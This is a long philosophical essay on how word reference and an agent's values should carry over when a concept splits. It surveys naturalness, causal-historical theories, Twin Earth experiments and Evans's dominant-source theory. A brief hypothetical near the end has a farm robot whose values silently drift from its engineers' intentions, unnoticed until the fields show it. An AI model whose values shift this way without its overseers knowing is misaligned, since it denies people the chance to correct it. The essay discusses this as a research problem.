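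The example of "mass" doesn't show that naturalness, rather than causal history, fixed the term's reference, as the magnetist claims. Physicists today generally use "mass" for rest mass, but they may have adopted that usage because it was convenient, whatever Newton meant. Williams also notes that a causal theory of reference would also pick out rest mass if rest mass had effects and relativistic mass did not.

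An agent that wanted as much mass as possible would act differently under the two positions. It would have to gather more matter if rest mass is the heir, but if relativistic mass is the heir, it could double the mass of the matter it already has by accelerating it to 87 per cent of the speed of light. Field's position suggests a third policy, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it increases both kinds of mass. Gathering matter would then be an improvement, but the value of accelerating it would remain unsettled, as in the cautious version of the heir rule.

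### Knowledge and lucky beliefs

In the case of mass, naturalness only had to break a tie. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) defends the simple theory that knowledge is justified true belief against evidence that seems to favour a more complicated theory. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that appear to refute the simple theory, and philosophers have since added many others. In one of them, Henry drives through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that it is a barn is true and justified, but many philosophers say he was too lucky to know it.

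Weatherson replies that intuitions about cases are often unreliable. To respect these intuitions, philosophers would have to replace a simple, largely successful theory with a complicated, disjunctive one. In the formula, the simple property's shorter definition more than makes up for its slightly worse fit with people's judgments.

*Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* rejects this defence and concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief. The defence also conflicts with Chalmers's proposed principle that naturalness should never overrule the judgments of people who know the relevant facts and have thought about them. The principle gives no clear answer in Henry's case, because people's intuitions about it are divided.

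Suppose someone values knowledge and learns to separate justified beliefs that are true by luck from those that are securely true. If Weatherson is right, the most natural candidate is again the undivided concept, which covers both, so the lucky beliefs would keep their value. That may satisfy someone who only wants to be right, but it would disappoint someone who wanted a belief that could not easily have been wrong.

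### Interpretations in terms of numbers

Williams accepts that naturalness defeats permuted interpretations but constructs a different kind of rival, using Leon Henkin's theorem that every consistent theory has an interpretation on which all its sentences are true. For example, a theory might have two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". If we name the two things "Fido" and "Betsy", let the names refer to the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0, both sentences are true.

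The same method works for everything a community takes for granted, provided those beliefs allow for a finite number of things. All the community's words then refer to numbers. A list can specify what each word applies to, so the whole interpretation has a finite length m, which is the same whatever the world is made of.

The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on what the world is made of, because Lewis defines words like "human" in terms of fundamental particles. Imagine a world that looks exactly like ours but in which quarks consist of smaller particles, those consist of smaller ones still, and so on. Each layer lengthens the definition of "human". With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation becomes longer than m, and the numerical one counts as correct instead. People in that world would behave just as we do, yet their names for one another would refer to numbers. Williams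 sees no reason to be confident that our world has few enough layers to avoid this result.

Numbers are not candidates when a concept splits, but the extra layers could still change which subclass keeps the value. Suppose usage slightly favours subclass a, but b has the shorter definition. If physicists discovered a layer that doubled the length of every definition, the difference λ·(L(a) − L(b)) would also double. The value could then move from a to b even though nobody had learned anything new about how they differ.

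One reply is that biology and other sciences of larger things have perfectly natural properties of their own, so that "human" needs no definition in terms of quarks. Williams considers this a serious drawback, since a theory of meaning would then require a particular view of the basic structure of the world. Weatherson argues instead, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, that a correct interpretation has to explain what people do as well as which sentences they accept. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about numbers, hearing it would give Daniels no reason to go there. The interpretation in terms of numbers is therefore ruled out because it fits badly with usage, which includes what people do, and not because numbers are unnatural.

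### Naturalness as part of what speakers mean

Weatherson denies that Lewis defined meaning as usage plus naturalness. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to rationality. People who have seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green but have no good reason to expect a grue one, so a charitable interpreter takes them to mean green. Weatherson still thinks "usage plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb for working out what a single word means when the rest of the language is clear.

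Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives naturalness an even smaller role. Lewis based his theory of language on conventions for using whole sentences long before he wrote about natural properties, and he never withdrew that theory. Schwarz reads the 1984 passage on the best balance as Lewis defending, on Putnam's terms, a theory he did not hold himself.

The heir rule does not depend on what Lewis believed, but Weatherson's distinction between metaphysical and epistemic naturalness affects it. A metaphysically natural property marks a deep similarity and appears in the laws of nature. An epistemically natural property is one that people can reasonably project from cases they have seen to cases they haven't. Colours are easy to project but not very metaphysically natural, while being an electron is highly metaphysically natural but hard to project for anyone who doesn't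 already know that it is natural. The two kinds could select different heirs, so a naturalness test has to specify which one it measures.

Philosophers often say that the discovery that whales are not fish showed that "fish" had always referred to a natural kind. Schwarz doubts this but says that, even if it is true, it doesn't require magnetism. Speakers may use "fish" to mean roughly "a member of the most natural class that includes these familiar examples". Naturalness would then matter because it is part of what they mean by the word. By contrast, no discovery about the hidden features of typical bachelors could show that some unmarried man is not a bachelor.

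Chalmers likewise argues that the role of naturalness reflects speakers' own attitudes. Speakers expect "mass" to pick out something natural. They expect this less of "weight", which might otherwise refer to mass, and even less of "Canberra".

If Schwarz and Chalmers are right, the naturalness test suits only values that an agent holds under concepts like "fish". A collector who wants gold because it is a particular element has a reason to stop valuing pyrite, but a stage designer who wants gold for its glitter does not.

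### Why naturalness should matter at all

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raised a more general challenge in 2018. In Sider's presentation, it begins by defining a grue-like counterpart for each natural property and calling these counterparts "shmatural". A relation called "shmeference" connects words to shmatural properties as reference connects them to natural ones. Believers in naturalness have to explain why people should care about natural properties and reference rather than shmatural properties and shmeference, and why caring about them is more than a human preference.

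Sider answers with an account of objectivity. A claim is not objective if its truth value would change under another meaning that serves the same purpose and is just as natural. Whether an appletini is a martini is not objective, because people could just as well have used "martini" more strictly. But suppose that Mars contains a single atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" mean all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but it is still an objective truth because lithium-minus is so much less natural than lithium. Sider argues that the claim that scientists should look for laws in natural terms is likewise objective, because the meanings of "should" that would reverse it are much less natural than the actual one.

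This defence of naturalness relies on naturalness, as Sider acknowledges. It is meant to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can reasonably resist the challenge, not to convert anyone else.

Even if the defence succeeds, it concerns what scientists should study. A physicist may have good reason to state theories in terms of rest mass but no reason to want more of it. The gap between what is best to study and what is best to value might be smaller for moral words such as "right", to which some philosophers also apply reference magnetism. In other cases, the heir rule needs a separate argument that the two coincide.

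### Simplicity in the interpreter's own terms

Williams considers a "parochial" version of the theory, which measures the length of definitions in the interpreter's language instead of the language of physics. If the interpreter speaks English, "green" is simpler than "grue", and a definition of "shoe" doesn't have to refer to quarks.

Williams finds several problems with the proposal. It seems arbitrary to use English rather than Mandarin. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the theory could wrongly imply that "vert" means green. It could also give wrong results for creatures in an environment for which English has no words. And it doesn't help with Newton, because English has a single word "mass", so the theory predicts only that Newton's word referred to mass, without specifying what mass is.

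The arbitrariness objection is less serious for the heir rule, which can measure simplicity in the vocabulary of the agent that holds the value, just as it can use a person's own typicality ratings. But Newton's case becomes harder, because a split changes that vocabulary. Before the split, a sorting machine can describe a vanadium rube only as "a rube that contains vanadium". If it adopts one word for each kind of rube, the two words are equally short and the subclasses tie. If it adopts a word for only one kind, that kind becomes the heir. The heir therefore depends on when the machine measures simplicity and which subclass it named first.

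### Natural abstractions in learning machines

A trained AI system builds its other concepts from internal features rather than from a dictionary. A parochial test could measure the length of the program the system needs to describe each subclass using those features.

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a game to show how such concepts can arise. The player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels and can flip the colour of each one. The player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly by storing a separate instruction for each of the 36 positions. But a system trained with a penalty on long programs is likely to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which need only one instruction each.

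The heir rule would be easier to use if different learners ended up with the same concepts, because it would then matter less whose vocabulary was used to measure simplicity. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world contains compact summaries, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge. For example, after a short time, the energy, volume and number of particles of a gas contain nearly all the information anyone could use to predict how it will behave.

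Wentworth later made the idea precise with the natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions. The parts of a system are approximately independent of one another once the variable is known, and one can recover the variable from a small portion of the system. For example, the typical genome of a tree species accounts for most of what the trees have in common, and biologists can reconstruct it from any moderate sample of them.

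This criterion might help an agent recognise a split. If a concept covers two species of tree, each species has a genome that explains what its trees share, but no single genome explains what all the trees share. However, both subclasses meet the criterion, so it would not tell the agent which one should keep the value.

### Evidence for convergence and its limits

Artificial neural networks provide some evidence of convergence. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several image-recognition networks with different designs had learned similar detectors for simple features such as edges and curves. A network trained on a different collection of photographs had some of the same detectors. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued more broadly that networks trained on different data and for different objectives, including image and text networks, are converging on a shared statistical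 model of reality.

This evidence is strongest for simple visual features. Edge detectors are close to the most efficient way of encoding an image, so we would expect many systems to learn them. The evidence is thinner for more complex concepts like "dog", which are the kind people attach values to. The networks also learned from photographs and text that humans made for human purposes, so they may resemble one another because of their shared data. That resemblance would still be useful to people who train AI systems on such data, but it wouldn't show that every capable learner finds the same subclasses natural.

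*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems will share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, may never form the concept "blue". To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a second system that plays the same pixel game under the same pressure for short programs, but with a different scoring rule. It scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square, so it would probably learn "rim" and "centre" instead of "top half" and "bottom half". The two pairs of concepts divide the pixels differently, since the top half contains ten rim pixels and eight central ones.

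A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that systems with different goals should still converge if their goals reward general abilities. If capable systems of this kind failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. Narrow systems, such as the two in the pixel game, use only some natural abstractions, so they may have few in common. More capable systems can also overcome the limits of their senses. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but developed concepts for both once they had instruments to detect them.

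This reply makes the hypothesis more plausible for very capable systems, but the heir rule requires more than shared concepts. An AI system and its maker could have all the same concepts and still disagree about which is simplest. The rule gives them the same heir only if they rank the subclasses in the same way.

A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits how far two rankings can differ. Let H be the makers' language and M the system's, and suppose that each can express any program. Then there is a constant c, which depends on how long a program it takes to translate between them, such that

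|L_H(p) − L_M(p)| ≤ c for every property p.

If subclass a is simpler than b in the makers' language by more than 2c, it is also simpler in the system's language. But the subclasses of one concept often have similar definitions, and a program that translates human concepts into a network's internal features could be very long, so the difference may not exceed 2c. In that case, we can't use the theorem to tell which subclass is simpler in the system's language.

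### When a system and its makers disagree

Suppose engineers train a farm robot to protect healthy crops. People judge the plants by leaf colour, while the robot also has an infrared sensor. Healthy leaves are green and reflect a lot of infrared light, so the two signs normally occur together. Then a disease leaves some plants green but reflecting little infrared, and a harmless mineral shortage turns others yellow but still reflecting a lot. "Green plants" is the simpler subclass in the engineers' terms, and "plants that reflect a lot of infrared" is simpler in the robot's. If the robot applies the heir rule in its own terms, it will protect the yellow plants and neglect the green ones, and the engineers may not realise that its values have changed until they see the fields.

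The engineers could require the robot to measure simplicity in human terms. That would make its choice easier to predict, but it would penalise any subclass that people can't describe briefly, and in this case the infrared sensor is the better guide to health. They could also let the robot choose an heir only when the same subclass is most natural in both vocabularies, and have it ask the engineers otherwise. The robot would then treat any disagreement about naturalness as a reason to find out why the farmers wanted healthy plants.

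## Choosing the subclass that matches the original samples

Causal tests, unlike naturalness, depend on how people came to have the concept. The simplest one assigns the value to whichever subclass supplied the original samples, the things people were pointing to when they first named the concept. If a family first used "warmth" for the heat of its fireplace, fires would keep the value no matter how many chili peppers the family ate later.

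The test comes from a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed around 1970. Most philosophers had held that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke objected that this description can be wrong. Devitt and Porter (2021) recount one of his examples in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*. People discover that tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion had made them look otherwise. "Tiger" would still refer to those animals, although they don't fit the old description.

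### From a sample to a word

According to the causal-historical theory, a word for a kind begins with a baptism, in which someone picks out a sample by pointing at it or describing it, and names its kind. Schloeder (2025), in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, treats baptism as a metaphor for whatever brought the word into use.

The word then applies to everything that has the same underlying nature as the sample. Putnam explained how this works for "water" in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Suppose someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. Then, for any possible situation W,

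x is water in W exactly when x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

Two samples of liquid are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties. Finding out whether they do may take centuries of research, so a community can be wrong about what its word applies to. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes's time could have distinguished from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold and been mistaken, because it lacked the hidden structure of ordinary gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have accepted the correction after seeing the metal behave differently from gold in experiments and learning why.

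The pointing can also go wrong. The speaker assumes the glass contains the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't want the definition to stand.

Later speakers inherit the reference from the people who taught them the word. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. The relevant samples may therefore be ones the agent has never seen. If Putnam had left money to protect elms, then under the sample test the money would go to the trees that botanists call elms, even though he couldn't have picked one out.

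### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument concerns Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. Its people speak English, but the liquid in their lakes and seas is a compound other than H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures.

Putnam sets the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. According to Putnam, Oscar₁'s word "water" already refers only to H₂O, and Oscar₂'s only to XYZ, because each word originated with local samples. If Oscar₁ travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid there water, he would be wrong, at least when he first arrived. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

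Suppose Oscar₁ values water for its own sake and learns about both liquids. Under the sample test, H₂O keeps all of the value and XYZ gets none, however similar they look and taste. For Oscar₂, the result is reversed. Since the two men think alike, nobody could tell which liquid either of them should go on valuing without knowing which liquid his word "water" was originally used for.

Oscar₁'s split is late, so strict refactoring leaves the value of XYZ open. Under the sample test, XYZ was never water, so the old value never covered it. Typicality doesn't provide this reason to exclude XYZ, since XYZ has every familiar feature of water. The same reasoning fits some other things people value. As Putnam points out, most people want a gold wedding ring to be made of gold, not just to look like it.

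### Counting the samples

One way to turn the theory into a score is to count. If S is the set of original samples, the score of each subclass is its share of them:

s(Cᵢ) = (number of samples in S that belong to Cᵢ) / (number of samples in S).

On Earth, H₂O scores 1 and XYZ scores 0. This score doesn't depend on anything the agent met after the baptism, unlike a typicality score based on frequency.

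In the mining town where nine out of ten "gold" nuggets were pyrite, the result depends on where the word came from, even though the town's own experience is the same either way. If the townspeople coined the word for their own nuggets, pyrite scores 0.9 and keeps the value. If they brought it from a place where jewellers tested their metal, the original samples were mostly real gold, so gold keeps the value.

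Kripke allowed for some impurity in the first samples of gold, which could have included a little fool's gold. But he thought that if speakers were badly mistaken in believing the sample was of one kind, they might declare that there are two kinds of gold, or stop using the word. Putnam similarly says that if both H₂O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. He adds that if the samples had no important structure in common, anything with enough of the familiar surface properties would have counted as water. Some diseases are like this, because their clearest cases share only a cluster of symptoms.

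So when the samples are mixed, neither philosopher picks one subclass over the other. The heir rule would still pick one, but the theory that supplies the score doesn't support that choice. If there are two kinds of water, both are water, and both keep the value, as they do under strict refactoring.

### Jade

Putnam's real-world example of a mixed kind is jade. The word covers two minerals with the same unusual texture: jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron.

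*A Review of Some Recent Research on Early Chinese Jades* (Douglas 2005) reports that early Chinese carvers worked mainly in nephrite. Jadeite became common in China only in the eighteenth century, so the original samples there were mostly nephrite rather than a mixture of the two minerals. The split came late for Chinese carvers, with nephrite in the position of H₂O and jadeite in the position of XYZ. The sample test would have reserved the name for nephrite, but jadeite came to count as jade as well.

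The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that the earlier meaning of "jade" had left the question open. In his view, speakers decided that jadeite was jade rather than discovering it, and they could have decided otherwise. In *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, Longy rejects this analysis, arguing that "jade" functioned in every way like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s. Longy instead distinguishes scientific natural kinds from everyday ones, so that jade can be one kind for jewellers and two for chemists.

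*Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, which draws on a 2007 history of the word by the philosopher Ian Hacking, describes how European chemists separated the two minerals in the 1860s. The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of its jade objects reached Europe. Damour found that the bright green stones had a different composition from nephrite, and in 1863 he named them jadeite.

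Even the original samples are uncertain. Hacking says that European mineralogists probably, but not certainly, had some nephrite before 1791. According to a book summarised in Lotus Gemology's *Jade carving in China*, Damour named Chinese jade "nephrite" because he thought it was the same stone as Mesoamerican jade, which a sixteenth-century Spanish doctor had described as a treatment for kidney disease. But the Mesoamerican stone was a pyroxene, the group of minerals that includes jadeite. The sample test would therefore favour nephrite for a Chinese carver, but it might favour jadeite for a European collector whose word went back to the Spanish doctor, even if the two admired the same bracelets for the same reasons.

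### What a sample is a sample of

Even a pure sample belongs to many kinds at once. A gold nugget is also a piece of metal, a yellow object and a lump of gold-197, the only stable isotope of gold. Something other than pointing at the nugget has to settle which of these kinds the speaker is naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the speaker has to name the nugget *as* gold and not *as* metal.

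Which kind a word originally named can determine which subclasses have a value. Suppose that someone values gold and a laboratory then produces gold-198, which decays into mercury within days. All the original samples were gold-197, and their history is the same whether "gold" named the element or the isotope. But gold-198 shares the value only if the word named the element.

In one of several solutions Schloeder describes, Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) add two things to the samples: foils, which are things the word is not meant to cover, and a list of properties that all the samples have and each foil at least partly lacks. The word refers to things with the inner constitution that helps cause every listed property in every sample and is absent from the foils. For gold, the list might include being soft and being easy to shape. A gold atom's 79 protons help explain both properties,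 while its neutrons make little difference to either, so the word names the element. But if people had identified gold only by its weight, neutrons would have mattered too, since they make up more than half of the atom's mass. The word might then have named the isotope.

This solution makes the heir depend on the list of properties, which probably reflects what people found useful or attractive about the samples. J. T. Reinikainen (2024) tries to avoid descriptions by arguing that each sample has a "super-explanatory" property, one that explains many of its other properties and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure, for example, explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why it dissolves so many things. Being a cat explains the whiskers and the hunting together in a way that being a mammal does not, so someone who points at a cat names cats rather than mammals. This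 brings the sample test close to the naturalness test, because the most explanatory property has to determine the kind before anyone can compare newcomers with the sample.

Another problem arises when every sample belongs to both subclasses. Schloeder takes the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Before in-vitro fertilisation, every woman who gave birth to a child had also produced the egg, so the original samples were all both genetic and gestational mothers, and each subclass scores 1. Doctors can now divide these roles between two women. If the word "mother" requires both roles, neither woman is the mother, and if it requires only one, both are. Schloeder argues that the earlier meaning gives no correct answer. The samples also give no reason to transfer whatever a child owes a mother to one woman rather than the other.

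### Lead and heavy water

Schloeder's main evidence that samples can leave such questions open comes from the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. Those in the same place were chemically identical but differed in atomic weight. One of these substances, then called radium G, had a calculated atomic weight of 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy wrote that radium G should count as lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead.

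Schloeder finds no sign that anyone argued about what "lead" really meant. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade and then settled on speaking of isotopes of a single element, apparently for convenience. Schloeder argues that if the original samples had already determined that radium G was lead, chemists would have had a fact to discover, and good scientists would not have settled it by convenience. A defender of the causal theory could reply that chemists may answer a question about words correctly without discussing it. But it is hard to see how further experiments on old pieces of lead could have shown that Russell's way of speaking was wrong.

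Heavy water raises the same issue. Its hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope with a neutron as well as a proton. LaPorte imagines a planet called Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of heavy water. He argues that chemists made the vague word "water" more precise when they classed heavy water as a kind of water, and did not discover that it was one. In his view, they could have made the word precise in a way that excluded heavy water.

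Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, raises a difficulty for this account. The order of events also gives some reason to doubt that chemists were free to choose whether to count heavy water as water. By the time they isolated it in the 1930s, they had been grouping isotopes under one element for about a decade, so excluding it would have meant treating hydrogen differently from lead. However, this may only mean that they made the choice earlier, when they decided how to speak about isotopes.

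Ordinary water has always contained traces of deuterium, so the original samples contained both kinds. As with carbon-14, the split matters little until someone has heavy water in bulk. Pure heavy water is poisonous to animals in large amounts, so a farmer who valued water for the sake of the livestock would have good reason to treat it differently from ordinary water, whatever chemists call them.

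### Which similarities count

Putnam accepted that human interests affect what counts as the same liquid, since they affect which properties are important. A liquid's composition usually matters most, but in some contexts "water" includes the impurities in Lake Michigan, and people might call XYZ water if they were using it as water. Martí (2023), in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, adds that the theory doesn't require hidden structures, so things could belong to a kind because they look like the samples or have the same function. A new item has to resemble the samples, but the samples don't determine which similarities matter. If function is what matters, XYZ would share the value in full.

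Kripke's version has less room for this, because he thought a kind has an essence regardless of anyone's interests. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell argues that Putnam needed this assumption for his verdict on Twin Earth. Chemists treat molecular structure as important because it explains how substances behave. According to current physics, no other compound could have all of water's observable properties. If explorers did find XYZ, chemistry would therefore be badly wrong somewhere, and people would lose their main reason for caring about structure more than behaviour. McDowell thinks what they should say about XYZ would depend on the theory that replaced current chemistry.

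This objection is less serious for ordinary splits. Gold and pyrite differ in behavior as well as composition, and chemistry explains the difference. But the objection suggests that a discovery large enough to split a concept might also change which similarities an agent has reason to care about.

### Experiments on Twin Earth

Most philosophers of language accept Putnam's general conclusion that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, a view known as externalism. The New Statesman (2025) quotes one of them, Sawyer, as saying "We're all externalists now." Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether other people share Putnam's verdict on the liquid.

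Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story about a substance or animal on Twin Earth that lacked the hidden structure of gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories it looked and behaved like the real thing, and in the other half it did not. Participants then chose between three statements: that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was a member in one sense but ultimately not in another. These were the results when it had the familiar appearance:

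| Kind | Member in one sense only | Member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81 per cent said it was not water, so appearance mattered.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated two statements separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the appearance was familiar, they gave an average of 4.73 to the statement that the thing was a member in one sense, and 4.39 to the statement that there was a sense in which it was not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4. People may have meant that the liquid was a borderline case, just as they might say that a man of slightly above average height is tall in one sense and not in another. Tobia and colleagues accept that they did not rule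 this out.

Context also affected the answers. The researchers told another 456 participants about either a university rule on supplying materials for science tests or a town rule, such as one against filling pools with water without approval. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth version as the real thing under the town rule. A similar experiment about genetically modified salmon had the same result with 150 people online and with 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon likewise argue that words for natural kinds sometimes refer by causal history and sometimes by description, depending on the conversation.

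Other results count against there being two separate senses. Devitt and Porter describe a 2009 experiment by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues in which participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17 per cent did. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, ran three further experiments and found that both appearance and underlying nature were central to people's judgments. The more similar a new sample was to the standard samples, the more willing people were to include it.

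Answers may also depend on training. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* found partial support among chemists for the idea that people who learn about H₂O come to treat it as the essence of water. Laypeople know the formula too, but it probably matters less to how they think about water.

### Two senses and one heir

If "water" has two senses, Oscar₁ may have held two values under one word. In the sense that depends on structure, only H₂O keeps the value. In the everyday sense, which depends on appearance and use, the two liquids are equally good examples of water, and strict refactoring would extend the value to both. H₂O keeps its value in either sense, which fits the cautious version of the heir rule, where only the value of XYZ is left unsettled. The version that gives XYZ no value requires that Oscar₁ never valued water in the everyday sense.

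The results of Haukioja and colleagues are just as much a problem for a rule that gives the whole value to one subclass. If membership comes in degrees, a value that depends on membership should too, so each subclass would keep a share based on how closely it resembles the original samples. XYZ might then receive half the value of H₂O. An agent could justify giving the whole value to H₂O only if it had a reason to ignore partial resemblance.

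Defenders of Kripke and Putnam reply that surveys don't settle what words refer to. Martí compares survey answers to the first reactions of philosophy students. When she asks a class whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", about 80 per cent say yes. The students have misunderstood the question, and they change their answer once she explains it. Survey participants might likewise agree with Putnam about XYZ after thinking about it properly, as he expected Archimedes to do about the metal. The graduate students in the salmon experiment spent longer on the survey than the online participants and gave similar answers, but even they took only about three and a half minutes on average.

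Devitt and Porter also distrust people's opinions about reference, because someone can use a word competently without knowing why it refers to what it does. They prefer to study how people use words, and hoped this would vindicate the causal-historical theory. Their story was about the "catoblepas", a beast with scales and poisonous breath that medieval scholars described after seeing wildebeests. If causal history determines what the word refers to, catoblepas are wildebeests, but if the description determines it, catoblepas never existed. According to Martí's summary, participants who saw both options split almost equally, while most of those who saw only one accepted it, whichever it was.

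Devitt and Porter blame such contradictions partly on the test, which used an unfamiliar word and a strange story. They still conclude that no single theory fits every word for a natural kind. Some words probably refer by causal history, some by description, and others by a mixture of the two. An agent would therefore need to know how a word refers before it could use the original samples to choose which subclass keeps the value, and the samples alone do not contain that information.

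## Choosing the subclass that is the dominant source of information

A word can come to name something new without anyone deciding to change its meaning. The sample test can't detect such a change, because it depends only on the things people first attached the word to. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a causal theory that also takes later experience into account. In his theory, a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, meaning the source of most of the important information. When a concept splits, Evans's test gives the old value to the subclass that supplied most of what the agent believes under the old concept.

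### Madagascar

Evans took his best-known example from a nineteenth-century book on place names, which *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) quotes. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied a corrupted form of the name to the island. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later Europeans meant to use it as Polo did. They all therefore met Kripke's condition for passing on a name, that the learner intends to keep its reference. If the original baptism determined the name's reference, people who say "Madagascar" today would be talking about that part of the mainland, and they clearly aren't.

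In *Notes on Marco Polo*, the historian Paul Pelliot argues that Polo wrote a form of "Mogadishu" and that a copying error turned it into "Madagascar". Martin Behaim's globe already showed an island with that name at the end of the fifteenth century. Europeans first called the real island Saint Lawrence, but by the middle of the sixteenth century the geographer Ramusio was treating it as Polo's island. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), also places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth.

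Evans's argument doesn't depend on these details, because he also gave an imaginary case, which Noonan recounts in *The Problem of Reference Change*. Someone accidentally swaps two babies soon after their mothers have named them. One of them is now a man everyone knows as Jack, but only because the other baby was given that name. Suppose the parents who raised him learn about the swap when he is thirty. The sample test would assign everything they felt for "Jack" to a stranger, while Evans's test would assign it to the man they raised.

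### From baptism to information

The University of Washington's teaching handout *Evans* reproduces a passage in which Evans says that Kripke "mislocated the causal relation". Kripke traces a causal chain from the baptism to the speaker's use of the name, whereas Evans traces one from the thing and what it does to the speaker's body of information, which is everything the speaker believes under that name.

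Evans illustrated the difference with a conversation in a pub. Someone overhears people talking about a man called Louis, who is in fact Louis XIII of France, and asks what Louis did next. The question is about the king. Years later the same person, who has forgotten the conversation, confusedly remarks that Louis was a basketball player. The chain of uses still leads back to the king, so on the baptism theory the remark is about him. Evans thought this made baptism almost magical. In his view, a word keeps its meaning only while whatever gives it that meaning continues to operate.

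Evans's theory also differs from the older view that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. A person sees an object only if it causes their visual impression, and matching the impression isn't enough. In the same way, a name refers to the cause of the information, even if much of it is false.

Evans wrote only about names, but Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, explain that the theory extends to words for natural kinds. As a score for the heir rule, it could take this form:

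s(Cᵢ) = (total weight of the information that comes from Cᵢ) / (total weight of all the information).

If every piece of information has the same weight, the score measures the quantity of information, which is still different from frequency. Someone eating their thousandth chili pepper learns almost nothing new about warmth, so peppers don't get a high score just because they are common.

### What makes a source dominant

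Evans held that dominance depends on more than the quantity of information. In one of his stories, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger comes to live nearby as a hermit, and the oldest villagers mistake him for Turnip. The younger villagers learn the name from them and use it for the hermit. Eventually the oldest villagers die.

If the older villagers passed on little about the youth, the hermit becomes the dominant source and the name now refers to him. But if they passed on many detailed stories that matter a great deal to the young villagers, the youth could remain the dominant source, even though the young villagers have only ever met the hermit. On learning the truth, the young villagers would then say that the man over the hill isn't Turnip after all.

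The weights in the score therefore have to reflect importance, but Evans gave no method for setting them. Noonan points out that Evans explained dominance entirely by how speakers would react on discovering the facts, and argues that this leaves Evans with no real alternative to the description theory. The same reactions would also show which of the speakers' descriptions are dominant, so the dominant source would always be the thing that satisfies those descriptions.

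This makes the heir rule circular. A concept splits when the agent discovers the facts, and the rule is supposed to guide the agent's reaction to them. If the agent already knows that it would say "the hermit isn't Turnip", it doesn't need a score. It could avoid the circularity by fixing the weights in advance, for example by counting every belief equally, but then it couldn't give a few treasured stories more weight than decades of small talk about the hermit.

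### The period without a referent

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described how a name moves from one bearer to another. Koch and Wiegmann divide his account into three phases. Suppose y replaces x and nobody notices.

1. At first, the name still refers to x.
2. As people gather information from y while keeping some from x, the name stops referring to anything. Nothing ties it uniquely to either of them.
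3. Once all the information from x has disappeared, the name refers to y.

Evans expected communities to have difficulty reaching the third phase, because old information survives in stories and habits. He thought that the name remained confused as long as any serious quantity of that information was left.

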